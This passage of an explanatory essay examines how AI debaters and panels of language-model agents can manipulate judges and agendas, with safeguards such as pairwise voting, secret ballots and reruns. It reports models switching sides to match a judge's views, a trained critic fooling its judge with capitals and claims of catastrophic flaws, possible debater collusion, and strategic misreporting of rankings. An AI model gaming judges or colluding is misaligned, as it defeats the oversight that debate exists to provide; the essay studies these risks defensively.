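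Researchers often assigned debaters the answers they had to defend. This removes one of a debater's main agenda powers, but it can also distort the results. Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that a consultant who must defend an answer it wouldn't endorse may look worse than a real consultant would. In "open debate", a 2024 alternative, one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it.

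When models can choose which side to defend, the judge's views seem to strongly influence their choice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, first recorded four models' views on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They then described to each model a judge whose values conflicted with its view and asked it to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

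The judge in these debates had instructions to be objective. It chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, even though the debaters changed, so choosing the side the judge favors could matter more than arguing well. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether choosing sides this way makes verdicts worse. On a factual question, a debater that picked the answer the judge already favored would be exploiting the judge's prior belief before the debate started.

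In the same experiment, the judge favoured the second debater when the debaters took turns. The last speaker in a debate benefits because nobody can reply, whereas in a panel it tends to help to speak first. Many experiments now remove this advantage by having both debaters write at the same time.

### Recent evidence on accuracy

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, using questions with correct answers. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people don't know well, such as "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and 507 people judged the debates across five experiments. By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

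People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate clearly helped people correct false beliefs, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Results for model judges were mixed. In one test, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall might be chance.

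This experiment gave the debaters little opportunity to manipulate the agenda. The researchers wrote the question and both answers, and they required each debater to keep to one consistent line of reasoning. That rule was meant partly to keep debaters from exploiting vague wording until both sides were saying the same thing. The gain for human judges is therefore evidence about debates in which the definitions and options are largely fixed.

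How much debate helps also seems to depend on the judge's ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested models on code, logic and mathematics and found that debate worked better than consultancy once the weaker model acting as judge was capable enough.

Google DeepMind researchers tested debate for its original purpose, training models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes experiments in which Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, Bob criticises it, and a model judge decides whether it is correct. When the researchers trained Alice with the judge alone, her accuracy rose and then fell as she learned to fool the judge. With Bob's criticism, her accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best result from training with the judge alone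 and the best result from training with the correct answers.

Bob too learned to fool the judge, by writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that the judge had to reject the solution because of a catastrophic flaw. In early experiments with no limit on the length of Bob's visible answer, Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limiting the length fixed this, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit may also cut out real criticisms. They suggest that different protocols or instructions for the judge might work better.

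### A bad question or a biased judge

All of these protocols begin after somebody has set the question. In the hospital example, both possible software suppliers break the legal rules on patient data. If each debater has to defend one supplier, the honest debater can win by correctly showing that its supplier breaks fewer rules. Neither debater gains by saying that the hospital should reject both suppliers. Letting the debaters choose their own answers would help only if the judge's instructions allow "neither" to win.

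An instruction to reward the most "useful" true statement leaves the judge to decide what is useful, while an instruction to minimise cost settles that criterion before the debate begins. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules, audit the results and revise the rules, while models do most of the judging. The designers would then control much of the agenda. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs are trying to win. If the debaters colluded, for example, they could leave a bad question unchallenged.

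A judge with a predictable bias is a more basic problem, because the theorems assume the judge's answers are correct. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner imagined people who always rate positively worded claims as likely and negatively worded ones as unlikely. Alice writes the smaller claims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can word them to suit this bias. Bob disagrees with the judge if he gives the true probability, but if he predicts the judge's answer instead, his estimates may contradict one another, and Alice can win by pointing that out.

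The wording of a probability can change a language model's advice, so a debater who words the last question could influence the answer without saying anything false.

Irving replied that there are two questions: whether the judge would reach a safe conclusion after examining every branch of the argument, and whether a short debate leads to that same conclusion. Debate protocols mainly address the second, and a systematic bias can lead the judge to an unsafe conclusion even after examining every branch. Irving thought some protocols might still withstand particular kinds of human error, but called the problem "a big issue" that needs more work.

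The problem also matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. It relies in part on the claim that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest. That claim is much weaker if the judge has a bias that a debater can learn to exploit.

Using several judges with different biases might help. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, panels of judges discussed the debate before giving an answer. When the judges were similar models, a minority that was right gave in to the majority more often than a minority that was wrong, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. A diverse panel gives less protection against a bias that nearly all its members share, though. Irving's example is that people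 like to believe a new safety scheme will work, which matters because many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research.

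## Which rules for panels and votes limit agenda manipulation?

Unlike the debaters in most AI debates, the members of a panel can often change the question and options as they go, so panels need other protection. Suppose five agents are advising a hospital on whether to hire transcription service X or Y, and X would win by three votes to two. Agent 4 points out that neither service meets the legal rules on patient data, and proposes searching again now. Agent 5, which wants X, suggests also listing a search later in the year. The agents rank the four options like this:

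| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search now | Search later | X | Y |
| 2 | Search later | Search now | Y | X |
| 3 | X | Search now | Search later | Y |
| 4 | Y | Search now | Search later | X |
| 5 | X | Y | Search now | Search later |

Searching now is the Condorcet winner, but X can still win. If each agent votes for one option, X gets two votes and the others get one each. If a coordinator asks the panel to accept or reject "search now", then "search later", then X, sincere voters reject both searches and accept X.

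### Counting every pair

The simplest protection is to collect full rankings and have a program compare every pair of options. A voting rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. Any such rule picks "search now" here, and the order of the list doesn't affect the count.

*Split Cycle* (2020) presents a rule that is Condorcet-consistent and resists clones. When majority preferences form a cycle, the rule ignores the narrowest win in it, or all the narrowest ones if several are equal. An option wins if it has no remaining losses. In the earlier example with options A to D, this rule eliminates D because all three voters prefer C to D, and it leaves A, B and C tied.

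The panel then needs a way to break the tie. A fixed priority order would return power to whoever wrote it, so it is better to draw lots after the ballots are in.

These protections are mathematically proven and add very little overhead for a panel of language models. They don't help if someone leaves "search now" off the list of options, or if an extra option changes how the agents rank the others.

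A panel that has to take options one at a time can also use the "full-amendment" procedure that Yang studies, which does better than asking "do you accept this?" An option wins if it beats each of the remaining options in separate majority votes, whereas the successive procedure requires a single majority that prefers it to all of them at once. "Search now" would therefore win even if it came first on the list. For any given order, the full-amendment procedure either picks the same winner as the amendment or successive procedure, or picks an option that a majority prefers to that winner. Cycles remain a problem, though, since the order C, B, A, D still leads to D.

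A group that uses the ordinary amendment procedure can require the agenda-setter's own proposal to be voted on first. That proposal then has to beat every other option in turn, so the agenda-setter can't improve its chances by adding more options.

### Why strategic voting survives

Agent 3 could try to help X win by misreporting its ranking. If it moves Y from last place to second, Y beats "search now" by three to two, and the three options form a cycle. Under Split Cycle, all three then tie. If the panel draws lots, agent 3 exchanges a certain second choice for equal chances of its first, second and last choices. If a fixed order breaks ties in favour of X, agent 3 gets its first choice.

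Another way of counting rankings wouldn't remove the problem entirely, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows. Where a voter ranks Y can still sometimes affect the choice between X and "search now", and the voter can exploit that.

The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. If a panel is choosing a single number, such as a budget, and its agents' preferences are single-peaked, the panel can take the median of their ideal values. An agent that wants more than the median gains nothing by exaggerating, and understating its ideal can only lower the median or leave it unchanged.

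In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick explored a different defence, in which a voter may be able to gain by lying but finding the right lie could take too much computation. Bartholdi and James Orlin later showed that instant-runoff voting is hard to manipulate in this sense. But such results describe how the computation grows in the worst case as elections get larger. As Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out, five options allow only 120 rankings, and a program can try them all.

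Yang adds that election problems that are hard in theory have often been solved quickly in experiments on realistic cases. Under the amendment procedure, the chair's problem isn't hard even in theory, because fast methods exist for working out which options to add or remove. Computational difficulty is therefore very weak protection for a small panel.

Uncertainty about the other ballots probably helps more. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wesley Holliday and others trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant-runoff voting was difficult. But instant-runoff voting can eliminate a Condorcet winner that has few first choices, so it isn't the best defence against someone who controls the agenda. Copies of one model may also be good at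 guessing one another's ballots, which would reduce the uncertainty.

### Who makes the proposals?

A voting rule can't choose an option that nobody has proposed. When one agent makes every proposal, it can sometimes lead strategic voters to its favourite result. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) studies a procedure in which a randomly chosen member proposes a replacement for the current position in each round, and everyone votes. The winner of the last round takes effect.

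Suppose a group decides in two rounds what percentage of a budget to spend on security. Members' ideal figures are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the median is 50. The current figure is 20, which is also the first proposer's ideal. If the first proposer leaves it at 20, the next proposer can win a majority for any figure between 20 and 80, since 20 and 80 are equally far from the median. If the first proposer offers 50, it wins and no later proposal can beat it.

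In the model, a member's loss is the square of the distance between the result and its ideal. The first proposer's loss averages 1,440 if it leaves the figure at 20, but is certain to be 900 if it proposes the median, 50. It therefore proposes the median to protect itself against a later proposer from the other side. If its loss were simply the distance, both choices would give it an average loss of 30, and it would have no incentive to propose the median.

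Gersbach and Valkanova prove that two rounds always lead to the Condorcet winner when members' ideals are fairly balanced. When ideals are more lopsided, an extreme starting point may survive if every proposer before the last also comes from that extreme. At most half the members are on that side, so the chance that this happens falls by at least half with each extra round. With six rounds, the Condorcet winner is chosen with a probability of more than 96.8%, provided the ideals meet two further conditions on how lopsided they are. Sincere and strategic voters reach the same result.

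The proof depends on the demanding assumptions that options lie on one line, everybody knows how the members' ideal options are distributed, and there are so many members that nobody proposes twice. Gersbach and Valkanova expect the result to hold approximately in large groups, but a panel of five agents isn't large. A program running such a panel could skip the proposals and take the median of private ballots. Random proposers would be more useful for complicated choices with no obvious median. The proof doesn't cover those choices, but selecting proposers at random would still prevent one agent from making every proposal.

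### What a veto can and can't do

Requiring more votes to pass a plan can also limit a proposer. In Ali's bargaining games with GPT-4.1, when interests conflicted, 15 of 24 plans passed under majority rule, and each of them harmed one group. When all three representatives had to agree, only two of 24 plans passed, and both helped everyone.

Ali also included games in which the representatives' interests matched. Across all 18 games, unanimity made results that left a group worse off than the fallback about 42 percentage points less common. The worst-off group gained about five points on a 100-point scale.

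The veto stopped bad deals but rarely led to good ones. When interests conflicted under unanimity, the two representatives who did not set the agenda made 24 counteroffers but never proposed the plan that would have helped all three groups. The agenda-setter put that plan to a final vote only twice.

In all 60 games of the final experiment, which used a Qwen model, the representative at risk of losing asked for a plan that would help everyone, but only six games ended in agreement. That number rose to 31 when Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. However, two of the four plans helped everyone, so picking a plan at random would also have put one of them to a vote about half the time.

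In all 60 games, putting the threatened representative's request straight to a vote would have offered a plan that helped everyone. Ali didn't test this as a rule, but the Qwen voters reliably approved such plans. A right to put an option on the ballot therefore looks at least as valuable as a veto. A veto also has a serious drawback, because an agent that likes the fallback can block every proposal.

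### Private answers before the discussion

An agent that answers first can influence everyone who reads its answer. To prevent this, a panel can have every agent write an answer before reading any others. In Kaesberg's comparison, which used Llama 3 models from 2024, average accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions was 58.3% with one starting draft and 62.8% with independent drafts. It reached 65.7% when the agents also exchanged answers simultaneously in each round instead of taking turns.

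Private drafts also remove one opportunity to manipulate, but they don't protect against a biased question, because every agent reads the same question before writing.

Consensus may put more pressure on agents to agree than voting does. *L-MAD* (2026), which compared the two on legal reasoning, found that voting worked better for models with about 8 billion parameters, because forced agreement led them to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong. Consensus generally worked better for models with at least 30 billion parameters.

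Kaesberg's results depended more on the task. The table gives average scores, leaving out approval voting, which often failed to reach a decision:

| Task | Model size | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 8 billion | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 70 billion | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD 2.0) | 8 billion | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD 2.0) | 70 billion | 69.9 | 56.4 |

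Neither voting nor consensus is more accurate on every task. Voting is better suited to limiting manipulation because agents can answer independently and a program can record each agent's choice. However, voting took about 15 times the computing time of a single model reasoning step by step, while consensus took about five times. These are rough estimates because they include waiting time.

A panel should also check its fallback rule, because an agent whose answer is the default could win just by keeping the others from agreeing. In the approval votes, each agent could approve as many answers as it liked, and the agents approved so many that answers often tied. On one set of knowledge questions, 59% of panels still hadn't decided after five rounds, and the system then used one agent's answer.

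### Secret ballots and withheld dissent

Hiding model names and running vote totals is an easy way to protect a vote. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four different models propose and vote on answers to hard science questions. When the models could see the votes so far, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when they couldn't. Showing which model had written each answer raised the share of tied votes from 14.1% to 23.2%, and GPT-5's answer won in 40.9% of cases, up from 29.8%.

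Kaesberg found no clear difference in accuracy between anonymous and named answers. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' findings, because Kaesberg's agents were copies of one model with different roles, and whose answer wins can change without much effect on accuracy.

Secret ballots can also reduce social pressure. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. They gave each model a preference in its prompt and told it that other members preferred the other fruit. There was no correct answer, so a model had little reason to think the others knew better.

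Four of the six models switched more often when the prompt said everyone would see their votes. GPT-5.1 switched more often only when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations or that the group would keep working together. The smallest Llama model showed no such effect. Designers should therefore keep the final ballot secret and avoid telling agents that other members will evaluate them.

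But a secret ballot can't recover dissent that has already disappeared. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model what happens to a small minority that has the right answer. An agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer with probability c. If it does, it also comes to accept that answer privately with probability a. Agents that keep stating their own views correct one another at a net rate γ. Each round multiplies the size of the minority by

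1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ.

The minority grows only if c, the rate at which agents withhold their dissent, is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, the limit is 37.5%. The minority then grows by 10% each round if agents withhold their dissent 25% of the time, and shrinks by 10% if they withhold it 50% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on tasks in which each agent held different clues, and compared the agents' public answers with their private ones. Agents withheld less when asked for honest answers and more when asked to value cohesion. On three of the four sets of tasks, discussion helped less as withholding rose relative to the limit. The relationship was unclear on the fourth.

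Reasoning models withheld less dissent, but they more often adopted the majority's answer in private too. They also tended to share evidence for their own answers and leave out contrary evidence. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents to state their private answers improved results only for GPT-4o mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

For models like those three, a secret ballot at the end of a discussion may come too late. Recording private answers at the start is more useful because it at least shows which agents changed their minds, so a person can check what persuaded them.

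### Rules from parliaments

Private ballots don't stop a chair from closing a topic early or a member from attaching an extra provision to a proposal. Human assemblies have long had rules against such moves. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) compares Robert's Rules of Order, an American manual for running meetings, to a specification for a system with hostile participants. The manual's requirement that members speak to the motion is a relevance test, and its limits on repeat speeches prevent one member from taking all the time.

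*Speculating About Multi-user Conversational Interfaces and LLMs* (2024) suggests that a program could moderate such meetings, because the job is mainly to interpret what people say and apply the rules. These analogies suggest rules to test in AI panels, but they aren't evidence that the rules work there.

A relevance rule requires an amendment to concern the proposal under discussion. It would stop an agent from attaching an unrelated question to the hospital's choice, but it can't stop a hostile amendment on the same subject. Powell's amendment to the 1956 school bill, for example, was plainly relevant. Relevance is also a matter of judgment, so the rule gives more power to whoever decides it.

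Division of the question lets members vote separately on parts of a proposal. It would have stopped the tax committee's chair from passing three unpopular applications as a package. But splitting a proposal can produce the discursive dilemma, as in the software example.

Robert's Rules limit this problem by letting members divide a proposal only when each part can stand on its own. For example, the committee can grant one shop's application and refuse another's. But agreeing that a software change is safe isn't a decision about what to do. A panel could likewise allow separate votes on separate actions, but not on the reasons for a single action.

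An appeal lets the agents on a panel overrule the chair. If the chair closes discussion before anyone has examined the data rules, one agent can appeal and the others vote on whether to continue. This doesn't protect the panel from a biased majority. Repeated appeals could also waste a lot of time, so each agent should have only a few.

An appeal should also be limited to the chair's ruling rather than cover the whole answer. When Kaesberg asked single agents to challenge a panel's final answer, they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. On most tasks, they challenged about 20% of answers without seeing the discussion and about 10% after reading it. Fresh agents may therefore be less inclined to defend a panel's work, but they aren't necessarily better at correcting it.

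There is less need for appeals when the chair follows fixed rules. One version of the controller in *Consilience* calls for a challenge when the group's confidence is high but its discussion has produced little new evidence. The thresholds are fixed, so anyone can check whether the controller applied them consistently. A language model still helps judge how much new evidence a message contains, which leaves some room for bias.

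The panel also has to decide who can change the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), an experiment on AI agents that write their own constitutions, each agent could propose up to two amendments every ten turns, and a simple majority adopted them without debate. In a panel, the same procedure would let a majority change the voting rule after seeing who was about to win. Rule changes would be safer if they took effect only from the next decision.

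### Running the decision again

Developers can routinely check whether a panel's verdict depends on the agenda. They can have fresh copies of the agents repeat the decision after reversing the list of options, rewording the question or breaking it down differently. Bito and colleagues used a simple form of this method when they swapped the apple and the banana and averaged the results.

Changing one thing at a time is best. Combining all 24 orders of four options with two wordings and two decompositions would require 96 panels. A reversed list, a few random orders and one or two other versions of the question would catch most large effects with far fewer panels.

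The developer should also rerun the panel on the original agenda, because panels can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a panel chooses X in nine of ten runs with the original wording and in three of ten with the new wording. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time. A different verdict in a single rerun is much weaker evidence that the wording matters.

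The program should flag any verdict that changes between versions and report which change caused it. Choosing the verdict that wins in most versions would give power to whoever writes them, who could include five that favour X and two that favour Y. This check can't detect a mistake that all the versions share, such as a missing option. Experiments on order and wording support this kind of check, but tests of how often it catches a deliberate manipulator would still be useful.

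### The hospital's decision from start to finish

These safeguards can work together. The hospital's panel could reach its decision like this:

1. The hospital sets the criteria and their weights before it sees the offers, and asks which service to hire. A program publishes the rules.
2. Each agent answers privately and lists anything that seems to be missing. Agent 4 reports the problem with patient data and proposes searching again now.
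3. The panel considers changes to the agenda one at a time. Two supporters are enough to add an option, so both searches go on the list. Agent 5 also asks for cost to count for more. This would change the criteria, so the program refers it to the hospital, which says no.
4. The agents discuss the options for two rounds, and the program releases each round's messages together. The chair tries to close the discussion before anyone has examined the data rules. Agent 4 appeals, and three agents vote to continue.
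5. The agents submit secret rankings, and the program compares every pair. "Search now" wins.
6. Fresh copies of the agents repeat the decision with other versions of the agenda.

Suppose "search now" wins again when the program reverses the list and when it rewords the question. In another version, the panel first votes on whether to hire anyone and then on which service. "Hire" wins three to two because agents 3, 4 and 5 each like one of the services best. X then beats Y, and the program flags the change of winner from "search now" to X.

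Agents 3 and 4 both want to hire a service, but each ranks searching again above hiring the other's favourite. A majority prefers searching again to hiring X, but the two-stage vote never compares these options. The hospital can therefore accept the original verdict with some confidence. If the agents' rankings had changed between versions, the count alone couldn't settle the matter, and the hospital would have to say which version better reflected what it wanted to know.

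The panel can add a few methods borrowed from elsewhere to this procedure. Agents can cross-examine a copy of an agent made before an objection was raised, which limits ambiguous wording. A program can compare the final question with the original to check for drift. To limit loaded descriptions, the panel can state numerical risks as chances of both success and failure.

### Fixing the question without blocking corrections

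One objection is that a panel shouldn't fix its question before it understands the problem. If the hospital had allowed no changes after the first step, it would have stopped agent 5's attempts at manipulation, but the panel also couldn't have corrected the hospital's own mistake and would have recommended a service that broke the law.

Letting agents propose changes openly, and deciding on each change separately, answers much of this objection. The agents can correct the question, but none can quietly replace it during an argument about something else. In the system that Tian and colleagues tested, a new answer interrupts the vote so that every agent can consider the updated list. An AI panel can restart a vote fairly easily, although an agent could keep adding answers to delay a decision it expects to lose. Limiting the number of additions would help.

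It makes sense to make it easy to add an option and harder to remove one or change the criteria. Under a clone-resistant rule, an extra copy of an option does little harm, whereas removing an option can eliminate the Condorcet winner. A majority shouldn't be able to keep an option off the list just because it dislikes that option. Decoys are still a risk when options are easy to add, so the program should also rerun the decision without options that nobody ranked highly.

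Open changes don't solve the whole problem, because somebody has to notice that the question is wrong. If all five agents are copies of one model, they may all miss the data rules. An agent that does notice may not speak up if it is prompted to value cohesion. Asking every agent privately what is missing makes an honest correction more likely, and adding a different model or a person would probably help more.

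The table lists the main moves and the safeguards against them:

| Move | Safeguard | What remains possible | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the order of votes | Ranked ballots and a Condorcet-consistent rule | Strategic voting, and control of tie-breaks | Agents must rank every option | Proof |
| Adding a near-copy | A clone-resistant rule | Decoys that change the rankings | Agents must rank every option | Proof |
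| Leaving out an option | A right for any two members to add one | Omissions that nobody notices | Longer lists and possible delay | Indirect support from bargaining experiments |
| Making every proposal | Random proposers | Manipulation in choices with several dimensions | More rounds | Proof under strict assumptions |
| Making a deal at one member's expense | Unanimity | Blocking every change to the fallback | Few agreements | Experiment with language models |
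| Influencing others by answering or voting first | Private first answers and secret ballots | A biased question that everyone reads | An extra round | Experiments with language models |
| Bundling separate proposals | Division of the question | Alliances between supporters of different proposals | More votes | Analogy with parliaments |
| Changing the subject | A relevance rule and a comparison with the original question | Hostile amendments on the same subject | Disputes about relevance | Mainly analogy with parliaments |
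| Closing a topic early | Appeal from the chair | A biased majority | Delay | Analogy with parliaments |
| Choosing a favourable wording or decomposition | Repeated decisions with other versions | Mistakes that all versions share | Several more panels | Experiments on wording, but little direct testing against manipulators |
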